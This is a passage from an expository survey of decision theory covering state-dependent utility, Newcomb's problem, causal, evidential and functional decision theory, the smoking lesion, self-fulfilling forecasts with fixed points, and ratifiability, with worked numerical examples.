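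Anscombe and Aumann had derived expected utility from axioms that include indifference to this timing. Drèze assumed only that the agent never strictly prefers the later toss, and that timing doesn't matter when one of the two gambles offers the same prospects in every state. With the other standard axioms, he proved that the agent values a gamble $f$ at

$$V(f)=\max_{p\in P}\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(f(\theta)),$$

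where $P$ is a set of probability distributions. The agent acts as if he could bring about any distribution in $P$ and picks the best one for the gamble he holds. If utility doesn't vary with the state, his choices determine $P$ uniquely. For the archer, an observer could discover that his chance of winning can be anything from 0 to 0.5. But the observer could not discover what the archer's chance would be if he had no bet.

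The theorem doesn't apply when the agent cares about the actions themselves, as with tiring effort. This excludes the student example, where studying itself takes 10 points off the student's payoff. The theorem also doesn't apply to a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the stakes rise, because the distributions he can bring about depend on the prize.

If utilities may vary with the state, choices reveal less about the agent's probabilities. Drèze and Rustichini, in a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, said that choices still identify the probabilities if the agent believes she can influence every state. Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states. One agent can vary the probabilities of all three, but the first and third are always equal, as in 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For another agent, the first state is always a third as probable as the third, as in 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. If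 the second agent's utilities are twice the first agent's in the first state, two-thirds of them in the third, and the same in the second, both agents make exactly the same choices.

Karni's theory handles costly actions. It replaces states with *effects*, such as passing or falling ill, whose probabilities may depend on the action. Before any new information arrives, an agent who takes action $a$ and holds a bet $b$ has expected utility

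$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid a)\,u(b(\theta),\theta)+v(a).$$

Here $\pi(\theta\mid a)$ is the probability of effect $\theta$ under action $a$, and $v(a)$ is the direct value of the action. For the student, $v$ is −10 for studying and 0 for not studying, and the formula again gives 80 and 30. It uses only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, so we don't need to know what $x$ is.

An observer can learn more from the agent's choices here because he sees the agent's preferences among actions as well as bets, and how both change with new information. Consider a man who can follow a strict diet to protect his heart and can also buy insurance. If a policy paid exactly enough to make him as well off ill as healthy, his only reason to care about the diet would be how unpleasant it is. A worrying blood test would then not change his preferences between diets. An observer who finds such a policy has a benchmark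 for comparing the man's utilities when healthy and when ill. Savage's approach lacks this benchmark and relies on the convention that the same consequence has the same utility in every state.

If there are enough such policies, and the actions shift the probabilities in enough ways, Karni's axioms yield a unique probability for each effect under each action. The axioms also give a foundation to the standard economic model of an employer who designs a contract for a worker. Correct probabilities matter in that model because, as Grant and Karni show, an employer who attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to a worker may write a contract that leads the worker to do the wrong thing.

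Baccelli objects that neither Drèze nor Karni recovers the agent's opinion about the world apart from her own influence on it, which is what an observer usually wants. But a modeller evaluating the agent's own options should use the probabilities that include her influence.

### Hypotheses as maps from strategies to outcomes

Response states require there to be a fact about what each act would lead to. This is hard to believe when luck plays a part, for example if the examiner draws the questions from a hat after the student has decided. A more general model replaces each definite result with a probability distribution. A hypothesis $h$ then gives the probability $h(o\mid s)$ of every outcome $o$ under every strategy $s$, and the agent has one prior $P(h)$ over hypotheses:

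$$EU(s)=\sum_h P(h)\sum_o h(o\mid s)\,u(s,o).$$

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model AI agents this way in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They define an environment as a function from policies to probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent starts out uncertain which environment it is in. A response state is the special case in which each strategy leads to one outcome for certain.

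The student might think the exam equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, she passes with probability 0.95 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. If it is hard, those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1. Averaging gives 0.9 and 0.3, so the expected utilities are again 80 and 30. Dominance reasoning is now valid and gives the right answer, since studying has a higher expected utility than not studying whether the exam is easy (85 versus 50) or hard (75 versus 10). She has only two hypotheses to weigh, and $x$ no longer appears in the calculation.

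If other people react to the agent's strategy, each hypothesis should specify what would happen under each whole strategy. A tram passenger decides whether to buy a ticket before knowing whether an inspector will be on board, so a state that lists what would happen on one trip with and without an inspector leaves out the effect of the inspection rate. Suppose the tram company gives equal probability to two hypotheses about raising inspections from 5% to 20% of trips: the share of passengers without tickets would fall from 12% to 4%, or stay at 12%. At the higher rate, it should then expect 1,600 fines a day, midway between the 800 and the 2,400 calculated earlier. The prior over the two hypotheses is the same for both inspection plans, although the expected share of passengers without tickets is not. Revising that prior as the fines come in is a problem of learning.

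### When the choice is evidence about the response state

Moving the effects of a strategy into the states deals with causal influence, but the choice of strategy can still carry information about which state is actual. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a very capable agent knows its environment and chooses the best policy for it by the agent's own standard, so the policy and the environment are correlated. An observer could learn about the environment from the policy, just as a visitor who sees local drivers avoiding the main road can guess that it is blocked. The drivers learn nothing from their own detour because they already knew about the road.

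The problem is harder for an agent whose inclinations depend on something she doesn't know. Suppose 20% of students don't study, and 90% of them pass because they learned the material in class. The other 80% study and also pass 90% of the time, but only 15% of them would have passed without studying. Every student would have a 90% chance of passing if they studied. If no one studied, the overall pass rate would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, as before. A randomised trial would therefore show pass rates of 90% with studying and 30% without, while the school's ordinary records would show 90% for both.

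If the student can tell which group she is in only from what she decides, then deciding not to study is good evidence that she would pass anyway. If she uses the same prior over response states for both acts, studying is worth 80 and not studying is worth 30. If she conditions on her choice, studying is still worth 80, but not studying is worth 90. Causal decision theorists would use the 30, because not studying would not cause her to have learned the material in class, while evidential decision theorists would use the 90. Listing the results of her acts in more detail would not settle this disagreement, since both sides can accept the same response states and still assign them different probabilities.

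## Letting the probabilities depend on the choice

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of whether an agent should treat her own choice as evidence. She faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor guessed her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed she would take that box alone. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, both for people who took one box and for people who took two. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969.

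The world parameter is whether the opaque box holds the million. Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, so they use a different probability for each choice:

$$EU(\text{one box})=0.99\times1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times0=990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{two boxes})=0.01\times1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

For both choices, causal decision theorists use the same probability $q$ that the opaque box contains 1,000,000, because the choice doesn't affect the contents. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000$. Taking both is worth 1,000 more at every $q$, so the theorists can choose without knowing $q$.

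The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the two theories to disagree. If its accuracy is $R$, conditioning favours one box when $1{,}000{,}000R > 1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-R)$, that is, when $R > 0.5005$. At 60% accuracy, conditioning gives 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for two, though Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes in that case. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts Nozick's guess and builds his analysis on predictors of modest accuracy.

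### Adding the decision rule to the model

A causal graph draws variables as nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff. No arrow connects the choice and the prediction, so something else in the graph must explain why they usually match.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, supply it by giving each variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, or strategy. The resulting *mechanised causal graph* has two routes from the rule to the payoff:

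- rule → choice → payoff
- rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

Here $D$ is the decision, $\tilde D$ is the rule behind it, $O$ is what the agent has observed and $U$ is utility. The notation $do(D=d)$ means that someone sets $D$ to $d$ from outside, overriding its usual causes. The three main theories differ in which variables they condition on and which they set.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Effect in the graph |
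|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $E[U\mid D=d,\,O=o]$ | The choice is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction |
| Causal | $E[U\mid do(D=d),\,O=o]$ | Setting the choice cuts the arrow from the rule, so the choice says nothing about the prediction |
| Functional | $E[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$ | Setting the rule changes both the choice and the prediction |

Functional decision theory gives the same expected payoffs as conditioning, 990,000 and 11,000, but here they are the effects of adopting one rule or the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed the theory, say the agent should choose the output of her decision function, given that the same function may also be computed elsewhere, for instance inside the predictor's model of her.

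MacDermott and colleagues identify two ways the theory departs from causal decision theory. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and she uses a *logical* notion of causality instead of a physical one. For example, if two computers run the same program, a physical change to one does not affect the other, but if the program itself gave a different answer, both computers would give it. The logical notion matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. It makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who chooses a rule by its physical effects also takes one box.

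Each formula needs different data. For the evidential formula, a modeller can record what similar agents choose and how they fare. For the causal formula, she can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. To learn the physical effects of a rule, she can assign rules at random instead.

Nobody has an equivalent procedure for functional decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues point out that there is no formal account of how to establish from observation or experiment, even in principle, how things would look if a program gave a different answer everywhere, though this is often easy to imagine. They suggest conditioning on the rule, $E[U\mid\tilde D=\tilde d]$, as a probably adequate substitute. This requires only observational data, a serious advantage for someone who has to put numbers into a model, and it seems to differ from functional decision theory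 only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined.

### Acting as one would have promised to act

The best argument for choosing rules comes from a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the million inside.

Suppose she sees the million. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, as before. So does an evidential one, because she already knows what is in the box and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. In the formula, conditioning on $O$ removes the dependence between her choice and the box's contents that came from the prediction. The predictor expects both to choose this way and usually leaves the box empty, so on average they get $11,000.

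Before the prediction, either of them would gladly have signed a binding promise to leave the $1,000 behind if she saw the million. With the promise in place, and the freedom to take the $1,000 if the other box is empty, she would expect

$$0.99\times1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000=990{,}010.$$

A functional decision theorist behaves as though she had signed. Her formula has no $O$ in it, so seeing the million doesn't change her evaluation of the rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this property *updatelessness* and show that it has two parts: the agent has to evaluate rules instead of acts, and she has to stop conditioning on what she has seen. If she evaluated rules but still conditioned on a full box, she would take both boxes.

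Critics answer that she can see $1,001,000 and gives up $1,000 of it for no benefit. She can reply that people who reason like the critics hardly ever see the million. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether to judge a decision at the moment of acting or to judge the rule that produced it, and calculating payoffs can't settle that.

If the predictor simply forecast whether she would take one box, she could make the forecast wrong every time by adopting the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". This would contradict the accuracy stated in the problem. In the graph, the prediction and the choice would depend on each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of her decision. A modeller can then assign any probabilities to the predictions given the rule, and any to the decision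 given the prediction, without contradiction.

### A case against conditioning

In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, entirely because more smokers have the lesion. Susan values smoking at 5 and cancer at −100. If she conditions on her choice, smoking is worth 5 − 50 = −45 and abstaining is worth −10, so she abstains. But abstaining can't remove a lesion, and for any fixed probability of having it, smoking is better by 5. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, including the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory.

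Evidentialists reply with the *tickle defence*. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them crave it, Susan can notice the craving before she decides, and the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion. If people with the craving have a 50% chance of cancer whether or not they smoke, smoking is worth −45 to her and abstaining −50, so evidential and causal decision theorists both tell her to smoke. The reply also corrects the common modelling mistake of conditioning on the act alone. An agent has to condition on everything else she knows too, and population statistics for smokers and non-smokers leave out most of what Susan knows about herself.

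The defence fails if the lesion acts through something Susan can't observe before she decides. Neal imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows the statistics, but the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule that tells them to smoke. Susan's craving then doesn't distinguish her from the others, and only her decision indicates whether she is likely to have the lesion.

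Ahmed considers such a case absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, so it would have to work through their desires. Neal answers that we can suppose everybody has heard of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected instead that rational people would all use the same rule, with or without the lesion. That is hard to accept, because careful decision theorists have disagreed for decades.

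In Neal's version, evidential decision theorists seem committed to abstaining, and may also be committed to buying useless information. Suppose Susan could take a test for the lesion, and that people who buy the test have the same 10% cancer risk as people who abstain. She would smoke whatever the result, since smoking would no longer be evidence about whether she has the lesion. Testing and then smoking is worth −5 minus the price of the test, compared with −10 for abstaining, so she would pay up to 5 for a test whose result doesn't affect what she does.

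Neal finds this plainly irrational. Ahmed answers the parallel argument about Newcomb's problem by arguing that the agent's act is a symptom of something before she gets the information but not afterwards. On his view, she therefore faces two different problems and may reasonably solve them differently. Anyone who assumes that the change can't matter is already assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong. Ahmed is right that the argument won't convince a committed evidentialist, but it does add to the counterintuitive results that an evidentialist has to accept.

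Functional decision theorists also tell Susan to smoke if the lesion works through her desire to smoke, because a different output from her decision function would not change whether she has the lesion. They can therefore defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without also defending not smoking.

### Who ends up richer

The usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Most people who take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take two leave with $1,000. According to this argument, the two-boxers' worse results count against the claim that their choice is rational.

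Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor had already decided who could be rich. Everyone who took one box could have had $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would want you to take both boxes.

Neal has a variant in which the question about riches has no force. The predictor makes a single prediction for everybody, and fills the opaque box for all of them if most people in the population would take one box. Participants learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Suppose a participant thinks the two equally likely and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, the probability that she is in the majority, and that the box is full, becomes

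$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

Conditioning on her own choice gives her an expected payoff of $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two. Yet the opaque box holds the same amount for everyone, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. People in both groups have treated their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

This is a good argument against treating the track record as decisive. The evidential calculation is the same as for an individual predictor of 80% accuracy, but the comparison of winnings now favours the other side. The argument doesn't refute evidential decision theory itself, because an evidentialist can say that she wanted the choice with the best prospects on her own evidence and was never comparing herself with the person next to her.

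### Predictors that could exist

Neal disagrees with Ahmed's claim that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face, and describes a predictor that needs only ordinary statistics. It sorts people into categories, using facts such as where they were born or whether they have taken a philosophy course, and estimates how many people in each category take one box. Getting the estimates requires some deception, because the first participants have to believe the predictor has a record of success that doesn't exist yet.

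In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it can predict one box for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77% for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which the theories start to disagree.

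A participant's conclusion should depend on how much she knows. The table shows her expected winnings, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, when she conditions on her choice and knows how the predictor works.

| What she knows about her category | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 770,000 | 231,000 |
| She is in the larger one | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| She is in the smaller one | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

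Once the agent knows her category, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theorists also take both boxes. A problem that looks like Newcomb's problem may therefore not be one. Neal discusses a story, written by defenders of one-boxing, in which a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and she knew that philosophy students nearly always take both. Before choosing, she could have worked out that the box was empty, so taking both was right even by evidential standards.

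Neal uses the table's pattern to argue for taking two boxes in the remaining row. If taking two boxes is better in each category, it is also better when she doesn't know her category. In real life, many obscure causes would link her choice to the prediction (upbringing, genes, books she has read), but he thinks taking two boxes would be right whichever of them were involved. He suspects that people take one box partly because these causes are harder to picture than a lesion.

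This is again the sure-thing principle, which evidentialists reject where the choice is evidence about the state. Neal replaces a mysterious predictor with one whose workings anyone can inspect. Many readers will find two-boxing more attractive as a result, but the disagreement about principle remains.

People seem to be somewhat predictable. Neal describes an experiment from 1992 in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes Newcomb problem, after falsely telling them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do worse with new people, since they picked it using the same 40 responses.

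Statistics of this kind couldn't reach an accuracy like 99.99%. Neal thinks that would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail, which may never be possible. If it were, and if an accurate simulation of a mind is itself conscious, a participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. Suppose she thinks each equally likely and wants the real person to do well. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

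$$\tfrac12(-1{,}000)+\tfrac12(1{,}000{,}000)=499{,}500.$$

Neal concludes that causal decision theory is right in both settings, recommending two boxes when the predictor is a statistician and one box when it is a simulator. He also doubts that functional decision theory adds anything. Against a simulator, the two theories agree. Against a statistician, functional decision theory either recommends two boxes, and so loses its claimed advantage of making people richer, or requires its followers to imagine that if they had decided differently, earlier participants would have too, which he finds extravagant. A functional decision theorist could still look for an intermediate case, in which a predictor models her reasoning accurately without creating a conscious copy of her. Neal admits that nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether such cases exist.

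### Measuring how well a theory performs

Arguments about who ends up richer rarely specify what is being compared. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) tries to make the comparison explicit with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. An agent is one draw of all the random terms. Separate variables represent the decision theory she follows and her own model of the world. Her model may be wrong, so a modeller can distinguish the expected utility she calculates from the true one.

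The measure Sjölander proposes is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow a given theory, for example through education. Two assumptions then let him rank theories:

- Each agent's model is correct about the quantities that her theory tells her to use.
- The theory she follows affects her utility only through the act she performs.

Under these assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, including evidential decision theory as Sjölander defines it. A new theory, *personal decision theory*, in which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for her rather than the highest average for the population, does at least as well as every other theory. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. A causal decision theorist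 in Sjölander's sense looks at the average and smokes, so if everyone follows that theory, 40% make the wrong choice, while nobody does if everyone follows personal decision theory.

The optimality result is less surprising than it sounds, because for a personal decision theorist, having a "correct" model means knowing exactly what utility she would get from each act. Nobody can do better than an agent who knows that and chooses the act with the higher utility. The difference between personal and causal decision theory also depends on defining the causal version by population averages. Many causal decision theorists would say that an agent should use everything she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant the personal version all along.

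His treatment of Newcomb's problem is more useful. The second assumption fails if the predictor can detect which theory people follow, because the theory then affects the contents of the box as well as the act. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough that evidential decision theorists take one box, and that it treats any two theories alike if they lead to the same act. Let $\Delta$ be how much the probability of a two-box prediction rises when the policy-maker imposes causal instead of evidential decision theory. The causal policy gains everyone $1,000 and costs them $1,000,000 × $\Delta$ on average, so it comes out ahead only if

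$$\Delta<\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.001.$$

If the predictor bases its prediction on age, sex and education, teaching people a new decision theory changes none of these. $\Delta$ is then zero, and people who follow causal decision theory get $1,000 more on average. If the predictor uses eye movements or brain activity and stays 99% accurate under either policy, $\Delta$ is 0.98, and people who follow evidential decision theory get $979,000 more on average. The predictor's past accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. A modeller has to find out what the predictor responds to, and whether changing how the agent decides would change it.

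The measure is for a policy-maker deciding what to teach. A causal decision theorist can accept that it would be better to have taught people to take one box, and still take both boxes when she faces the choice herself.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Conditioning on an act seems to require a probability for the act, because the usual definition, $P(B\mid A)=P(B\text{ and }A)/P(A)$, divides by $P(A)$. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that an agent who is still deliberating should not assign any probabilities to her options. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects their arguments.

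Spohn starts from the idea that the odds at which a person would bet on an event reveal her probability for it. Suppose a woman would rather stay at home than go for a run, and the difference is worth $4 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays back $15 if she runs. The $5 gain outweighs the $4, so she takes the bet and runs. A bet that costs $4 and pays back $6 has the same odds, but the $2 gain is too small, so she declines. Her decisions depend on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so there is no betting rate from which to infer her probability of running.

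Rabinowicz replies that the argument works only if the agent is certain that she would run after taking the first bet, because otherwise she might lose her $10. But if she is certain that she will act rationally and can work out what is rational, she can already predict what she will do, and Spohn didn't mean to assume that.

Levi combines the bet and the act into one decision. Suppose the woman prefers staying at home and can buy a bet that pays $10 if she stays. She can choose "buy the bet and stay at home", and Levi argues that she should accept any price up to $10, because she is sure to win if she stays. That would make her probability of staying at home 1. In Levi's view, an act that she is certain she won't perform isn't an option for her. Only the best acts would therefore count as options, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

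Rabinowicz objects that someone who is willing to do two things together may not be willing to do just one of them. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to pull out and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she isn't sure she will pull out. In the same way, the woman may not want to pay $10 for the bet if she has any doubt about staying in.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that there is no room for such doubt, because the combination is itself one of her options and she can be sure of carrying out what she chooses. If she considers the bet separately, she is predicting her behaviour and has stopped deliberating about it. Levi doesn't regard probabilities for one's own acts as incoherent, but he thinks they have no use in deliberation and that using them to calculate expected values would make the principles of choice empty. His reply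 is convincing only for an agent who never doubts that she will follow through, which strongly idealises the people decision theorists usually have in mind.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds that the thesis would cause problems well beyond decision theory. People deliberate all the time, so gaps in their probabilities would be widespread, and these gaps would undermine the ratio formula for conditional probability and the standard rule for updating beliefs.

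Evidential decision theory could still work even if Spohn and Levi were right. As Rabinowicz points out, the theory needs the probabilities of consequences given acts, and an agent can have those without having probabilities for the acts, provided that someone could fill in the missing probabilities consistently. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the calculation of 990,000 and 11,000 used the predictor's accuracy but not the probability that the agent would take one box.

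But she must not have too many conditional probabilities. Suppose she also thinks she would take one box with probability 0.977 if the million is there and 0.0043 if it isn't. Together with the 99% accuracy, these figures imply that she will take one box with probability 0.3, whether or not she has thought about it.

A causal decision theorist may need a probability that depends on the choice more than an evidential decision theorist does. If she is 30% likely to take one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304, and it rises to 0.99 as she becomes sure of taking one box. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever that probability is. When neither act dominates, the best choice can change as she makes up her mind. Some decision theorists look for a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once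 she is sure she will make it.

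## Beliefs that change what they are about

A published forecast can change the event it forecasts. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this feedback made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter people's behaviour and so invalidate itself.

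Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow, as Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon showed the same year in a paper on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from public ones. Simon considered voters who join the likely winner or rally to the likely loser. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote without a published forecast, but a share of $0.65-0.25p$ if a pollster published the forecast $p$, because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. If the pollster publishes her private prediction of 54%, the candidate gets 51.5%, but if she publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52% and the forecast is correct.

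### None, one or several consistent beliefs

A *belief map* $f$ takes the probabilities an agent could adopt and returns the probabilities that would be correct if it did. A *consistent belief* is a fixed point of this map, $f(p)=p$. The same definitions apply to forecasts of a quantity, such as a vote share. The pollster's map is $f(p)=0.65-0.25p$, and its only fixed point is 0.52. An ordinary prior has no effect on what it is about, so its map is constant.

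Some belief maps have no fixed point. Suppose a school gives intensive tutoring to any pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and that a certain pupil will graduate with the tutoring and fail without it. Then

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } p\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

If the school predicts 0.4, she is certain to graduate, and if it predicts 1, she is certain to fail. No prediction is correct. Smaller jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data on public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils just below the cutoff for extra help are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

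If $f$ is continuous, a consistent belief must exist. The difference $f(p)-p$ can't be negative at $p=0$ or positive at $p=1$, so it must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Proving the same for beliefs about several things at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself. The probability distributions over a finite list of states form such a set.

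A map can also have several fixed points. Imagine that a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw. A newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that the bank will fail, and each depositor independently withdraws with probability $p$. The bank then fails with probability

$$f(p)=3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

Since $f(p)-p=-p(2p-1)(p-1)$, the consistent beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1. A newspaper that everybody believes would be right whichever of these it published, so an accurate forecast could start a bank run or prevent one.

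The three fixed points differ in what happens after a small mistake. If the newspaper publishes 0.6, the correct figure is 0.648. If it corrects the forecast to 0.648, the correct figure becomes 0.716, then 0.803, and so on towards 1. Starting from 0.4, the same corrections lead towards 0. The fixed point at 1/2 therefore *repels* nearby beliefs, while those at 0 and 1 *attract* them. In general, a fixed point attracts if the slope of $f$ there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is 1.5 at 1/2 and zero at both ends.

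### What a forecaster has to know

The theorem guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecaster. If half the voters ignored the pollster and voted as they would have without a forecast, the correct forecast would be 52.9% instead of 52%.

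Palacio-Vera's own model makes this less demanding in some cases. Its "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, while its "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise expectations that turn out wrong. With enough hermits, the group settles into a stable equilibrium, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people will believe her. With only trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, so she needs credibility more than knowledge.

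Continuity is harder to justify. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) set out to refute Simon's proof. One complaint about the proof is that it treats vote shares as continuous, although voters come in whole numbers. This matters little if voters react to the forecast one at a time, because the share then moves in steps of one vote and some forecast will be within one vote of the truth. The jump is a much bigger problem if a forecast above some threshold makes a whole party give up campaigning. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious difficulty in a model of an economy under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

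A forecaster can handle jumps in how outcomes respond to forecasts by randomising. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studied forecasts that affect outcomes but not the characteristics of the people they describe. He proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomised forecasts that pass a collection of calibration tests, however outcomes respond to them. Each test requires the error $y-p$, multiplied by some function of the person's characteristics and the forecast, to average close to zero.

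In the school example, a forecaster with many such pupils could predict 0.499 for a random half of them and 0.5 for the rest. All the pupils given 0.499 would graduate and all the others would fail, so the overall graduation rate would almost exactly match the average prediction. The forecasts pass only because the tests barely distinguish 0.499 from 0.5, so a single forecast would be of little use to a parent.

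### Ratifiable choices

An agent's belief about what she will do can be self-referential too. It may change her view of the world parameters, and so change what she wants to do. Let $U(b\mid a)$ be the expected utility of act $b$ when the probabilities are those she would have if she were sure of doing $a$:

$$U(b\mid a)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid a)\,u(b,\theta).$$

Act $a$ is *ratifiable* if $U(a\mid a)\ge U(b\mid a)$ for every available $b$. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Skyrms (1990) gave this definition in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. The definition combines evidential probabilities with a causal comparison, because conditioning on $a$ changes the probabilities of the states but switching from $a$ to $b$ does not.

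In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is sure she will take one box expects $990,000 and thinks she would get $991,000 by taking both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. An agent who is sure she will take both expects $11,000 and thinks she would get $10,000 by taking one, so taking both is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted the ratifiability requirement to exclude one-boxing without building causal ideas into his theory, though Skyrms's definition needs a causal judgement about what counts as a state.

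Ratifiability doesn't always single out an act. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who perfectly predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges for only that act to pay. Act 1 pays 1 if predicted, and act 2 pays 2. Both acts are ratifiable, even though act 2 leaves the agent better off.

The example also undermines Jeffrey's and Ellery Eells's hope that evidential and causal decision theorists would agree by the end of deliberation. Once an agent is sure she will choose act 1, it is worth 1 and act 2 is worth 0 by causal standards, since the demon has already prepared for act 1. But act 2 was worth 2 by evidential standards until she decided. Skyrms proved that no coherent, continuous model of deliberation makes the two theories agree in every case.

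### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no act is ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper describe a man in Damascus who meets Death and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death follows an appointment book written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city the book lists.

Suppose survival is worth 10, travelling to Aleppo costs 1 and the predictions are perfect. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability $p$, he must also think that the book names Aleppo with probability $p$. A causal decision theorist in his position calculates

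$$U(\text{Aleppo})=10(1-p)-1,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=10p.$$

Going to Aleppo is better if $p$ is below 0.45, and staying is better if it is above. Once he is sure of either city, he prefers the other. His belief map therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.45, much like the map of the pupil at the school. The difference is that he is indifferent at exactly 0.45, so he could go to Aleppo with any probability, including 0.45. That is the only consistent probability. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani covers such maps, which return a whole set of values at a jump. (Reflective oracles, a later construction for agents that reason about one another, also randomise at such points.)

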